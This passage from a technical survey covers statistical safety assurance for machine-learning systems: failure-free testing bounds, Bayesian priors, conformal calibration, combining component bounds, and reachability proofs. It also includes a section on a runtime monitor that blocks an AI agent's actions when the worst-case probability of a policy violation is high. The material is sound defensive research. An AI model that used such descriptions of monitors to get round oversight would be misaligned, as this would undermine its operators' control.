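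Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian calculation. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failure. A thousand hours of failure-free testing can therefore justify belief in a median life of a million hours only if the observer more or less believed it already. They add that a system may well be this reliable, but nobody would know until it had been used for a very long time.

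The same argument applies to distribution-free bounds, which don't reduce the number of cases needed. Standards have had to allow for the difficulty of testing that many cases. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. UK nuclear guidance went further and did not allow claims that safety-critical software had a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand, a level that about 30,000 failure-free demands could support. Plant designers then had to use separate protection systems to reduce the risk further.

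### Evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. When the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and a prior chosen for convenience can make the result more optimistic than anyone intended. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this choice by using conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs and the method finds the least favourable prior that fits them.

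The main belief is a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal g. To claim a weaker rate p after n cases without failure, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at g and the rest just above p. The resulting confidence is

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the claim that a driverless car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. A classical calculation by the RAND Corporation requires 275 million fatality-free miles to support that claim. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

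For the delivery vehicle, 90% prior confidence that it meets a goal of 1 in 100,000 reduces the whole-vehicle test from 2,995 encounters to 755, while 10% prior confidence raises it to 5,191. But the classical 95% limits how often the test procedure passes a bad vehicle, whereas the Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief about this vehicle.

The 90% needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest verifying a simple backup system that uses no machine learning, or using the record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, an observer who started with no prior knowledge should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in eight projects would justify 90%, but only if the projects were similar and each was known to have met the goal. Showing 1 in 100,000 by testing takes about 300,000 encounters per project.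 Even with the 90% justified, no amount of failure-free testing can support a claim stricter than the goal.

The method also limits how far evidence carries over to a new version. After 69 million fatality-free miles with the old version, an assessor who is certain that the new one is no worse can make the same claim without further testing. An assessor who is 99% confident of this needs another 19 million miles with the new version. One who is 80% confident needs 170 million, more than the original test, because the strong prior belief that the old version met the goal doesn't apply to the new one.

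Under this approach, even one failure can greatly increase the amount of data needed. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a single death raises the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can fail by missing a danger or raising a false alarm. If the assessor's beliefs allow that either type of failure may be impossible, one observed failure can reduce the worst-case confidence to zero, and no later run of successes restores it. An analysis that ignores the type of failure makes recovery look feasible.

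They also considered an assessor who doubts that successive cases are independent. This assessor's confidence rises at first as failure-free cases accumulate, then falls towards zero, because a long run of successes might only mean that conditions stayed easy. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, likewise found that if an assessor starts with too little confidence, favourable tests will eventually reduce it further.

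### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling saves data by testing dangerous cases more often than they occur and giving each a smaller weight in the estimate. In a simplified example, suppose pedestrians step out from behind parked vans in 1% of encounters, and the camera model breaks its limit only in those. An overall violation rate of 1 in 1,000 then corresponds to 1 in 10 among the van encounters, so 29 van encounters without a violation are enough to show with 95% confidence that the overall rate is below 1 in 1,000.

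The saving depends on both assumptions. If the true share of van encounters is 3%, the same 29 tests support a bound of only 3 in 1,000. If low sun also causes errors, tests with vans give no information about those errors. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need a validated model of the operating conditions or detailed data about them.

Simulation can produce far more cases than road driving, and Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, against 20 million on real roads. Three million simulated encounters without a violation would support a violation rate of at most 1 in a million inside the simulator. To claim a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 on real roads, the engineers must also show that the simulator understates the real rate by less than about 1 in 1,000. Without further assumptions, showing this again takes thousands of real encounters.

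### Rare unsafe outputs from a language model

The same problem arises with language models. A model may give an unsafe answer to a particular prompt once in a million attempts, and showing this would take about 3 million responses to that prompt alone. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) instead predict how many responses a prompt can receive before the first unsafe one. They calibrate a lower bound on that number so that it holds for 90% of prompts.

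Most prompts produce no unsafe response within any affordable number of attempts, so the researchers know only that the first one comes later. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. The method adapts statistics from such trials:

1. A trained model predicts several candidate bounds for each prompt, from cautious to bold.
2. The researchers give each calibration prompt a probability of selection, based on the prompt alone. They sample responses to the selected prompts up to a predicted number, with a fixed cap, and skip the others.
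3. They weight each selected prompt by one over its selection probability and estimate how often an unsafe response arrives before each candidate bound.
4. They keep the boldest setting for which the estimated failure share, there and at every more cautious setting, is at most 10%.

The weights are exact because the researchers chose the selection probabilities, whereas a road tester has to estimate how often each kind of encounter occurs. The researchers set the probabilities to make the average weight as small as the sampling budget allows. The responses to one prompt may depend on each other, as they do when an attacker keeps rewording a request, but the prompts must be independent draws from one distribution.

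Davidov and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, with 99,442 sentence openings from a toxicity data set. They generated about 30 million responses and labeled them with an automatic classifier. Over five runs, coverage stayed close to the 90% target at every sampling budget, and larger budgets gave higher and therefore more useful bounds. The uncalibrated predictions were too low on this data but too high in a synthetic experiment. A simpler way of allocating the samples gave invalid bounds at small budgets.

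The formal guarantee is weaker than the measured coverage. With confidence 1 − δ, coverage is at least 90% minus √((2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ)/m), where m is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest possible weight. The synthetic experiment used 45,000 calibration prompts and a γ of 10, so the guaranteed coverage at 95% confidence is 78%. Even with γ at its minimum of 1, it would take about 21 million prompts to guarantee coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 90%.

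The 90% coverage is also an average over prompts, so Davidov and colleagues warn that a user can't pick the prompts with the highest bounds and expect 90% coverage among them. Because a classifier supplied the labels, the bound applies to the first response the classifier flags, which may come before or after the first one a person would call unsafe.

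## Combining component bounds into a system bound

The delivery vehicle meets its target of 1 unsafe encounter in 1,000 if the camera model and the path predictor each exceed their error limits in at most 1 encounter in 2,000. This follows from the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, however the failures are related. But the sum can be several times the true rate, and it lets engineers claim almost no safety benefit from backup components.

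### How failure probabilities add

In a chain of contracts, a component's guarantee G can fail because its assumption A fails, or it can fail even though A holds. Therefore

P(G fails) ≤ P(A fails) + ε,

where ε limits the probability that G fails when A holds. In the braking proof, A is "both errors stay within their limits" and G is "the vehicle stops in time". The proof makes ε zero as long as the brakes work. Brakes that fail in 1 encounter in 10,000 would add 0.01%, for a total of 0.11%, and the engineers would have to demand lower failure rates from the two models.

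*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) gives a slightly tighter rule for cases where each stage's limit applies given that all earlier stages succeeded. The success probabilities then multiply, so two stages with 5% limits together fail at most 9.75% of the time instead of 10%. Standard conformal calibration doesn't provide such conditional limits. The gain is also negligible when failures are rare. For the vehicle's two models, it lowers the bound by 1 in 4 million.

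The relation between failures matters far more for backups. The table shows two components that each fail in 1% of cases.

| Relation between the failures | At least one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Always together | 1% | 1% |
| Independent | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Never together | 2% | 0% |

If the vehicle needs both components, the union bound of 2% is at most twice the true rate. If either one is enough, the lowest bound that holds under every kind of dependence is 1%, the same as for a single component. A second distance sensor therefore adds nothing to the guarantee until the engineers have evidence about joint failures. To claim that both sensors fail together in at most 1 case in 10,000, they need to run both sensors together on about 30,000 cases without a joint failure.

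When component failures are positively dependent, a chain that needs every component to work fails less often than it would under independence, while a system with a backup fails more often. In Li's worked example, two stages each fail 5% of the time, with a correlation of about 0.3 between their failures. The probability that at least one fails is 8.3%, compared with 9.75% under independence, and the probability that both fail is 1.7%, compared with 0.25%.

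Buying the two components from different suppliers may not remove the dependence. Li used six open language models to study a security agent that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the variant of attack. On one data set, the failures of the two steps were almost uncorrelated. On the other, the correlation was 0.51 whether the same model or different models did the two steps. It disappeared when Li shuffled the cases between steps. The likely cause is that some inputs are hard for every model.

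### Wrong certificates and separate conditions

The chances of a wrong certificate add in the same way, which is why the vehicle's two models get only 2.5% each. Vin and colleagues instead assume that all evidence is independent and multiply the confidences, so two results at 99.9% confidence give 99.8% together. Two models tested on the same recordings break that assumption, because an unusually easy set of encounters makes both look good. Adding the two 0.1% chances of error also gives 99.8% confidence, to within 0.0001 percentage points, so engineers can avoid the assumption with almost no loss of confidence.

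Guarantees that hold only on average over calibration sets can also be added together, but the total still holds only on average. As Li points out, it doesn't bound the risk of the particular chain that someone has calibrated and installed.

When two bounds cover separate conditions, they can be averaged, weighted by how often each condition occurs, instead of added. Suppose the camera model's failure rate is at most 0.05% by day and 0.2% at night, and 80% of encounters happen by day. The overall rate is then at most 0.8 × 0.05% + 0.2 × 0.2% = 0.08%, whereas adding the bounds would give 0.25%. If 40% of encounters happened at night, the weighted bound would be 0.11%, above the vehicle's target.

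Vin and colleagues use this idea to save testing time. They prove a contract for the conditions that the sensor manufacturers' guarantees cover, then sample scenes at random. Scenes that meet those conditions count as passes without a simulation, so all the simulation time goes to the rest. In their braking study, the guarantees covered 35% of scenes. Eight hours of testing showed that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% without the guarantees, both at 99.8% confidence. In a second study, of a drone flying along a wall in wind, the guarantees covered 53% of scenes and raised the lower bound from 99.61% to 99.81%. Vin and colleagues assumed that the guarantees hold and did not test them, so the improvement depends on that assumption.

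### Calibrating the largest score

When engineers can run every stage on the same labelled cases, they can calibrate the whole chain at once. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) does this by giving each case a single score, the largest of its stage scores. All the stage scores lie at or below a threshold exactly when the largest one does. If the cases are exchangeable, so are their largest scores. The ranking argument for split conformal prediction then applies unchanged, and all stages are covered together with probability at least 1 − α.

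The stage scores need a common scale. For the vehicle, the engineers could divide each distance overestimate by its 1-metre limit and each path error by its half-metre limit. A threshold of 1.2 would then mean limits of 1.2 metres for the distance overestimate and 0.6 metres for the path error. For the fixed braking contract, they can count the encounters in which either score exceeds 1. They then need 2,995 encounters with no such case, the same number as in a whole-vehicle test, instead of the 7,376 needed for separate certificates.

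Kotte tested the method on a three-stage text pipeline that finds names in news sentences, links each name to a database entry and assigns it one of 18 types. The experiment used 1,000 sentences for calibration and 500 for testing, with a target of 90% joint coverage. Calibrating each stage separately at 90% gave 86.5% joint coverage. The union bound, which calibrates each stage at 96.7%, gave 93.4%, and calibrating on the largest score gave 96.4%. The average prediction set was the same size for all three. In a synthetic six-stage pipeline, separate calibration covered all stages only about 53% of the time, which matches 0.9^6.

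An efficient method would give a result just above 90%, so 96.4% is not in itself a success. The result was also 96.4% when the target was 95%, and the threshold was identical in all five random splits, which suggests that many scores were tied.

At a target of 80%, the largest-score method covered only 76.6%, compared with 88.7% for the union bound. A likely reason for the shortfall is that the test sentences were harder than the calibration sentences. At a 95% target, the name-finding stage alone covered 90.6% of the test sentences, but it averaged 95.0% when Kotte pooled all the sentences and split them again at random. A version of the union bound with unequal allowances also fell short, reaching 83.4% when its guarantee was 90%. Kotte suggests that a single threshold works best at stricter targets, which might explain large prediction sets but not coverage below a guarantee that applies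 at every target.

The experiment has another weakness for safety claims. Each stage's score is one minus the model's confidence in its preferred answer, so it doesn't depend on the true answer. The reported coverage therefore measures how often all three models were confident enough, not how often they were right. The proof works for any score, but a bound on errors needs scores that compare outputs with the truth.

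Replacing a stage voids a joint certificate. A new camera model changes the largest score in some encounters, so the engineers must rerun the whole chain on the calibration set and find a new threshold. They also need true answers for every stage in every encounter. With separate certificates, they would recalibrate only the camera model, if the path predictor's certificate doesn't depend on which camera model comes before it.

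### Passing prediction sets through a program

Many systems put ordinary code after a trained model. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction*, Ramalingam, Park and Bastani (2024) calibrate the model and then run the code on the model's whole prediction set. They use abstract interpretation, which runs a program on sets of possible values so that the result contains every output those values could produce.

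One example program counts the people within 300 pixels of the left edge of a picture. An object detector returns a list of objects, each with a category and a position. The calibrated version returns a set of possible categories and a range of positions for each object. A person whose range lies entirely within 300 pixels of the edge adds 1 to both ends of the count, and one whose range straddles that boundary adds 1 only to the upper end. If the true detections lie in the prediction set, the true count must lie between the two ends. The ordinary code adds no probability of error, so only the trained models' failure probabilities need to be added up.

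In Ramalingam and colleagues' example image, the true count is 2, but the detector misses one person and the plain program returns 1. Calibrating the final count directly gives 1 ± 1, or a range of 0 to 2. Passing the detector's prediction set through the program gives a range of 1 to 3. If neither calibration fails, the true count lies in both ranges, so the program can return their overlap, 1 to 2. The overlap can miss the true count if either range does, so the two failure rates must add up to no more than the total allowed.

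Long programs tend to produce wide ranges because abstract interpretation combines the worst values from each step, even if they never occur together. Suppose the delivery vehicle's camera model estimates that the pedestrian is 8 metres away, with an error bound of 0.9 metres, and the predictor estimates that the pedestrian will come 2 metres closer, with a bound of 0.4 metres. The estimated gap is 6 metres, but the guaranteed gap is only 4.7 metres. If large camera errors rarely coincide with large path errors, calibrating the error in the gap itself would give a smaller margin. Ramalingam and colleagues calibrate intermediate results for this reason. Their approach requires knowing the whole program in advance and limits the freedom to calibrate parts separately and reuse them.

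### Worst-case risk for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and calling other software, and the order of its steps isn't fixed. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the risk of each action before the agent takes it. The monitor receives a probability for each uncertain fact, such as whether a file contains private data. Rules written in Datalog, a logic programming language, determine what follows from those facts. The monitor blocks the action if the highest possible probability of a violation exceeds a set threshold.

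In one example, an agent wants to send material from two user messages to an outside service, and the policy forbids this if either message refers to a certain company. A classifier estimates the probability of such a reference as 0.45 for the first message and 0.25 for the second. A monitor that converts each probability to yes or no at 0.5 would conclude that neither message refers to the company and allow the action. The probability that at least one does is 0.45 if the second refers to the company only when the first does, 0.5875 if the references are independent, and 0.70 if the messages never both refer to it. A monitor that applies a threshold of 0.5 to the worst case, 0.70, blocks the action.

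For two messages this is just the union bound. Longer sequences of actions combine facts with "and" as well as "or", and the same fact may appear in several places. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore compute the worst case with a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. It has one unknown for each combination of true and false facts, namely that combination's probability. The programme maximises the total probability of the unsafe combinations under these constraints:

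- No probability is negative, and together they sum to 1.
- Any combination that contradicts the rules has probability zero.
- The combinations in which a given starting fact is true have a total probability within the known limits for that fact.

In another example, file a is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file b with probability 0.2. The agent runs a redaction tool on file a, which fails with probability 0.1, then merges the result with file b and sends it to a vendor. The merged file is sensitive if b is sensitive, or if a is sensitive and the redaction fails. In the worst case, the tool fails only on sensitive files and never when b is sensitive, so the risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Assuming independence gives 0.272. A policy that blocks transfers at 30% risk would therefore stop this one only if the risk is calculated for the worst case. The difference can be much larger. If failures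 are assumed independent, running the same redaction tool twice reduces a 10% failure rate to 1%, but the tool may miss the same data both times, which would leave the rate at 10%.

The exact programme quickly becomes too large because 20 facts have more than a million combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a semidefinite programme, whose unknowns are only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs. They first rewrite the rules, adding intermediate facts where necessary, so that each derived fact depends on at most two others. The probability of "u or w" is then P(u) + P(w) − P(u and w), which uses only those unknowns. For 20 facts, the unknowns form a symmetric matrix with 231 distinct entries. The programme requires this matrix to be positive semidefinite, a condition that true single and pair probabilities always satisfy.

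Every real distribution satisfies these looser constraints, so the maximum can't be lower than the exact worst case. It may be higher, because some matrices that satisfy the constraints don't correspond to any distribution. The monitor may then block an action needlessly, but it never allows one whose exact worst-case risk is above the threshold. Operators can also add what they know about dependence. If they knew that the risks from the two messages were positively correlated, the worst case would fall from 0.70 to 0.5875.

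On sequences of shell commands, the semidefinite method blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the 20% threshold, and no others. A simulation that assumed independence blocked only 60% of those actions. The semidefinite method took 0.2 seconds on average. The experiment tested the calculation, not the real rate of leaks, because the researchers generated the input probabilities at random. They also left out the larger tasks, for which they couldn't compute the exact answer.

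For a real agent, engineers would get each tool's error bound from tests, and the chances that those bounds are wrong would add up. The analysis also assumes that attackers can't influence how often the tools fail.

Even with accurate inputs, a system bound can become uninformative on long tasks. If an agent merges 100 files that each have a 1% chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive is 63% if the files are independent, but 100% in the worst case. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can approach 1 on long sequences and attribute this to the lack of assumptions about dependence. To lower the bound, operators would need evidence about how the failures are related, since a better solver wouldn't help.

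### Risk budgets for separate stages

In some systems the stages can't fail together, so their risks add exactly. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a cascade of three language models. The cheapest model answers first, and if its confidence is too low, the query goes to the next. The cascade accepts at most one model's answer for each query, so the probability of accepting a wrong answer is the sum of the three models' contributions.

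A model's contribution is the number of wrong answers it accepts as a share of all queries, including those it doesn't answer. If a model accepts 10 of its answers in a test of 100 queries and 2 of them are wrong, its error rate is 20% but its contribution is 2%. The designers divide a total risk budget among the models and fix the confidence thresholds. Then, for each model, they run the whole cascade on a fresh set of n queries. A model that accepts m wrong answers passes if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is no larger than its budget. The cascade goes into use only if all three models pass. Each model's expected contribution then stays within its budget, so the expected total stays within the total budget, even if the models' errors are correlated.

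The experiments used public tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and everyday reasoning. With a total budget of 45%, all stages passed on all three tests, and the cascade accepted wrong answers for 17%, 24% and 35% of test queries. The smallest budgets that passed were 35%, 30% and 40%, which are far too high for a safety case.

Dividing the budget also caused failures that a single check of the total would have avoided. On the mathematics test with a 25% budget, the three corrected contributions totaled only 18.2%, but the cascade failed because the third model's contribution of 3.12% exceeded its budget of 3.07%. The designers did learn from the separate checks which model to change.

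The guarantee again holds on average over possible certification sets. On the general knowledge test, the first model met its 26.3% budget with 81 accepted errors in 318 queries. At 95% confidence, those counts support an upper limit of about 30%, so the model would have failed a test that required that level of confidence.

If no model is confident enough, the cascade returns the most confident of the answers it already has, and Sun and colleagues count that answer as zero risk even if it is wrong. The cascade rarely used this fallback in their main tests, but one that rejected every answer would have no risk by this measure, however many wrong answers it returned. The middle model alone was also cheaper and more accurate than the certified cascade on all three tests, so a certified risk budget doesn't make the design a good one.

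In the security agent, both stages can fail on the same input, so the sum of their budgets is an upper limit on the system's failure rate. Li asked how much an auditor could reduce that limit when the stages come from different suppliers and nobody can recalibrate them together. For two stages with failure rates p1 and p2, the system's exact failure rate is p1 + p2 − q, where q is the share of cases in which both fail. Subtracting a lower confidence bound on q therefore reduces the limit.

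With more than two stages, subtracting the overlap of every pair can subtract too much. Suppose three stages each fail in 1% of cases, always the same ones. The separate rates add up to 3% and so do the three overlaps, so the result is zero, but the true rate is 1%. Li's valid version links the stages in a tree, a set of connections without loops, and subtracts only the overlaps along those connections. Three stages have two connections, so the result is 3% − 2% = 1%. In general, though, the stage failure rates and pair overlaps don't determine the system's failure rate. Li constructs two cases in which each of three stages fails half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time, yet the probability of at least one failure is 73% in one case and 96% in the other.

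Subtracting the certified overlap between the two steps' failures lowered the bound only slightly. The agent's two steps had a total error budget of 10%. Averaged over 12 combinations of model and data set, their audited bounds added up to 10.6%, and subtracting the overlap reduced this to 9.9%. Directly counting the cases in which either step failed gave a bound of 8.6%, but with a much smaller audit it gave 12.4%, which was worse than the original budget. Measuring overlap requires running both steps on the same cases, and once an auditor has done that, the direct count is usually the better choice.

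### Calibrating on the inputs a component will receive

All these sums assume each component's bound applies to the inputs it receives in operation. The delivery vehicle's path predictor uses the camera model's position estimates. If the engineers calibrate the predictor on positions from the laser scanner, its bound applies only to accurate positions. Suppose the camera model's distance estimate is 0.3 metres too long in one frame and 0.3 metres too short half a second later. The pedestrian's apparent speed is then wrong by 1.2 metres per second, which shifts a two-second prediction by 2.4 metres. Both estimates satisfy the camera model's contract, which limits overestimates to 1 metre, but the path error is almost five times its allowance.

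That contract also places no limit on underestimates, because they are harmless to the braking controller, but they can cause problems for the path predictor. A contract that is sufficient for one downstream component may need a two-sided limit, or a limit on how fast the error changes, before another component can rely on it.

The engineers can deal with this in two ways. They can run the camera model on the recorded encounters and calibrate the path predictor on its outputs. The resulting bound is realistic, but it applies only to that version of the camera model. Or they can score each encounter by the largest path error that any permitted sequence of camera errors could cause. This bound still holds for a new camera model that meets the same contract, but it will be larger and harder to compute.

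Upstream components also determine which cases reach the next stage. The second model in a cascade receives only the queries on which the first had low confidence, and these are probably harder than average. An error bound computed from a random sample of all queries would be too low for them. Sun and colleagues avoid this by running the complete cascade during certification, but changing the first model then invalidates the later models' results too.

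Li's agent handles selection by running its second step once for each possible attack category that the first step returns. Whenever the returned set contains the true category, the matching version of the second step receives the case, as it did during calibration. If the agent followed only the most probable category, the first step's coverage guarantee would not ensure that the matching version received the case.

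### Choosing between joint and separate calibration

Joint calibration is the better default when one team can run every stage on the same labelled cases. It needs fewer cases, accounts for any dependence between stages, and automatically gives each stage realistic inputs. Frequent model updates are not a strong reason against it, because rerunning an updated chain on old recordings takes only computing time. But the team needs true answers for every stage and must allow for repeated use of the same test recordings.

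Separate calibration makes sense when suppliers won't share their models, when some components can't run on recordings, or when one component serves many products. A camera supplier with ten customers can certify one contract instead of ten complete vehicles. The customers then add the failure rates and check that the contract covers the inputs and conditions on their routes. They should fix each component's share of the failure budget before testing, but the shares needn't be equal. A component that is cheap to test can take a small share, which leaves more for the others.

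Engineers can also combine joint calibration with separate certification. For the delivery vehicle, they could calibrate the camera model and path predictor jointly and certify the brakes separately on a test rig. If the brakes get 1% of the failure budget, they can fail in at most 1 application in 100,000. Showing this with a 1% chance of a wrong certificate takes about 460,000 applications without a failure, assuming one application per encounter and rig conditions that match the road. This leaves the two models a joint failure limit of 0.099% and a 4% chance of a wrong certificate, which requires 3,250 recorded encounters with no violation by either model. Together, the two certificates support the 1-in-1,000 target with 95% confidence.

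## Verifying a control loop with a calibrated perception bound

The braking proof uses one limit on the distance error for a whole encounter. In a vehicle that steers and brakes continuously, an error in one picture changes the next command, which changes what the camera sees. Geng and colleagues have the most developed method for such a loop. They use a calibrated bound for the camera and network and a conventional proof for everything else.

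### The loop and its reachable sets

Four equations describe the loop, with k counting the time steps:

- z_k = p(x_k): the camera turns the true state x_k into a picture z_k.
- y_k = g(x_k) + v_k: the network's estimate y_k is the true value g(x_k) plus an error v_k.
- u_k = h(y_k): the controller turns the estimate into a command u_k.
- x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k): the current state and the command determine the next state.

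The engineers know f, g and h, but they have no formula for the camera, p. Geng and colleagues' test systems include Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb the right-hand hill. The state is the car's position and velocity. One neural network estimates the position from a greyscale picture, and another chooses the thrust.

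Reachability analysis computes, for each time step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for all the steps analyzed. The analysis starts with all permitted starting states, works out every command the controller might give, and applies f to get the next set. It approximates each set, and any error makes the set too large.

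The program applies the bound on perception error at the controller's input. Suppose the car is somewhere between −0.50 and −0.48 and the error is at most 0.05. The program must then cover every estimate from −0.55 to −0.43. This widens the range of possible commands, which widens the next set of possible states, and the growth compounds over the run. A loose bound in the early steps can make the later sets too large for the program to prove anything.

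The car's true state can leave its reachable set only if some earlier error exceeded its bound. So if there is a 95% probability that all the errors in a run stay within their bounds, the true state stays inside the reachable sets with probability at least 95%.

Another approach replaces the camera with a learned image generator and checks the network on every picture the generator can produce. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) builds a generator whose inputs are the state and a few physical quantities such as lighting. On an emergency-braking test with colour pictures, which nobody had verified before, it determines whether the car is safe for over 80% of the state space. The guarantee needs no failure probability for the network, but it applies to a real car only to the extent that the generator reproduces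 what the real camera would see.

### Whole trajectories as calibration cases

Successive errors in a run depend on each other, so each calibration example has to be a whole trajectory. The simplest way to cover every step is to calibrate a separate bound for each one and add up the failure probabilities. For 95% coverage over the 90 steps of Mountain Car, each bound can fail in at most 1 in 1,800 trajectories. A finite conformal bound at that rate needs at least 1,799 calibration trajectories. Geng and colleagues used 1,500, so this method would have made all 90 bounds infinite.

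Scoring each trajectory by its largest error avoids this. The 1,500 trajectories give 1,500 scores, and the 75th largest bounds the error at all 90 steps at once. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a score of this kind. The errors within a trajectory may depend on each other in any way, but the engineers need recordings of the complete true state.

When errors grow over time, as they do when a model predicts a pedestrian's path, a single bound for all steps is looser than necessary for the early steps because the large errors at the end determine it. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the error at each step by a weight before taking the largest weighted error. If typical errors are 0.1 metres at the first step and 1 metre at the last, weights of 10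 and 1 put them on the same scale. A threshold of 1.5 on the largest weighted error then gives bounds of 0.15 metres at the first step and 1.5 metres at the last.

An optimiser uses trajectories outside the calibration set to choose the weights that minimise the threshold. For simulated pedestrians, Cleaveland and colleagues used 50 trajectories to choose the weights and 596 to set the threshold. With a target of 95%, their bounds covered 95.6% of complete paths over 100 random splits, while separate bounds for the 20 steps covered 99.5% and were much larger. For the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter, the figures were 95.3% and 99.3%. The bounds shrank more for the pedestrians than for the F-16, probably because the pedestrian errors had a longer tail, which makes the extreme scores needed for separate bounds especially large.

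### Error bounds that depend on the state

Perception errors often depend more on the system's state than on how long it has been running. Camera images blur at high speed, and a laser scanner may get misleading reflections at certain angles. For the delivery vehicle, the distance error might reach 1.5 metres when a pedestrian is far away but only 0.3 metres when the pedestrian is close.

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the state space into regions and calibrates an error bound for each. A trajectory's score for a region is its largest error in that region. The method divides the allowed failure rate among the regions, so the union bound covers the whole run. The vehicle has no access to its true state, but the reachability program can apply these bounds because it tracks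 the possible true states.

Using more regions lets the bounds fit the errors more closely but leaves a smaller failure allowance for each region. If every trajectory passes through every region and the total allowance is 5%, each bound is the 25th-largest of 1,500 scores with three regions and the 10th-largest with seven. The first version of the method gave all regions equal allowances. Geng and colleagues also let them differ, so that a region with a few very large errors can have a bigger allowance and a smaller bound.

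They choose the regions with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly keeps the best half of 1,000 candidates and replaces the rest with combinations and random variations of the ones it kept. The search favours small bounds in regions that the system visits often and in the early steps, when errors have the most time to compound. It uses separate trajectories, as with the time weights.

For each study, the table compares the version that had the smallest reachable sets with the best result from time-weighted bounds. Size is the sum of the sets' widths for Mountain Car, and of their areas for a small racing car, over all steps.

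| System and bounds | Size of reachable sets | Test runs within the error bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, seven regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car, time-weighted | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car, nine regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car, time-weighted | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

For Mountain Car, the regions reduced the total width by 21% but took five times as much computing, because the program has to follow each part separately whenever a reachable set straddles the border between two regions. It took at least four regions to beat the time-weighted bounds, and with two regions the total width was 9.5 or more. The difference in coverage means little, since a method with true coverage of 95% could easily score 94.2% on 2,000 test runs.

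Geng and colleagues blurred the pictures in all 4,000 runs, although they had trained the network on sharp ones. The blur caused large errors at some positions, which suits a method based on regions. They call this a test under distribution shift, but the calibration runs were blurred too. The result therefore shows that calibration can make up for a network's poor training, but not that the bound would still hold if conditions changed after calibration.

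The racing car is a tenth of full size and uses a laser scanner to steer round a corner. The regions barely changed the total area, but they raised the proven distance from the wall to 20.95 cm, compared with 19.82 cm for the time-weighted bounds in the table. The 97.5% coverage is well above the target, probably because the union bound over nine regions is too conservative.

Most of the computing time went on the controller, which steers fully left or fully right depending on the sign of the estimated error. If the range of possible estimates includes zero, the program must follow both commands, and the number of branches can double at each step. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches into one larger set that contains them all, which keeps the proof valid but makes it less precise. With at most 25 branches, analysing five seconds of driving took 49 hours and proved a distance of only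 9 cm. With at most 100, it took 109 hours and proved the full 20.95 cm.

The 95% in both studies is an average over calibration sets. Claiming 95% for one calibrated system, with 95% confidence, would require splitting the 5% chance of a wrong certificate among the seven Mountain Car regions. Each bound would then be the fourth-largest of the 1,500 scores instead of the tenth-largest, and the reachable sets would grow.

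### Comparison with counting failures

The calibration data in these studies are complete runs of the finished system, so engineers could simply count how many runs failed. If none of the 1,500 Mountain Car runs failed, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.2%. The reachability proof allows a failure rate of up to 5% and takes days of computing.

Reachability looks even worse at the delivery vehicle's target of 1 failure in 1,000. With seven regions and 95% confidence, the engineers would need about 34,600 trajectories, even if they used the largest error in each region as that region's bound. Testing the whole vehicle takes 2,995 trajectories without a failure. Geng and colleagues suggest weighting the regions the way Cleaveland and colleagues weight time steps. Each trajectory would then have a single score, so 2,995 trajectories would be enough for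 calibration, though the engineers would need some more to choose the weights.

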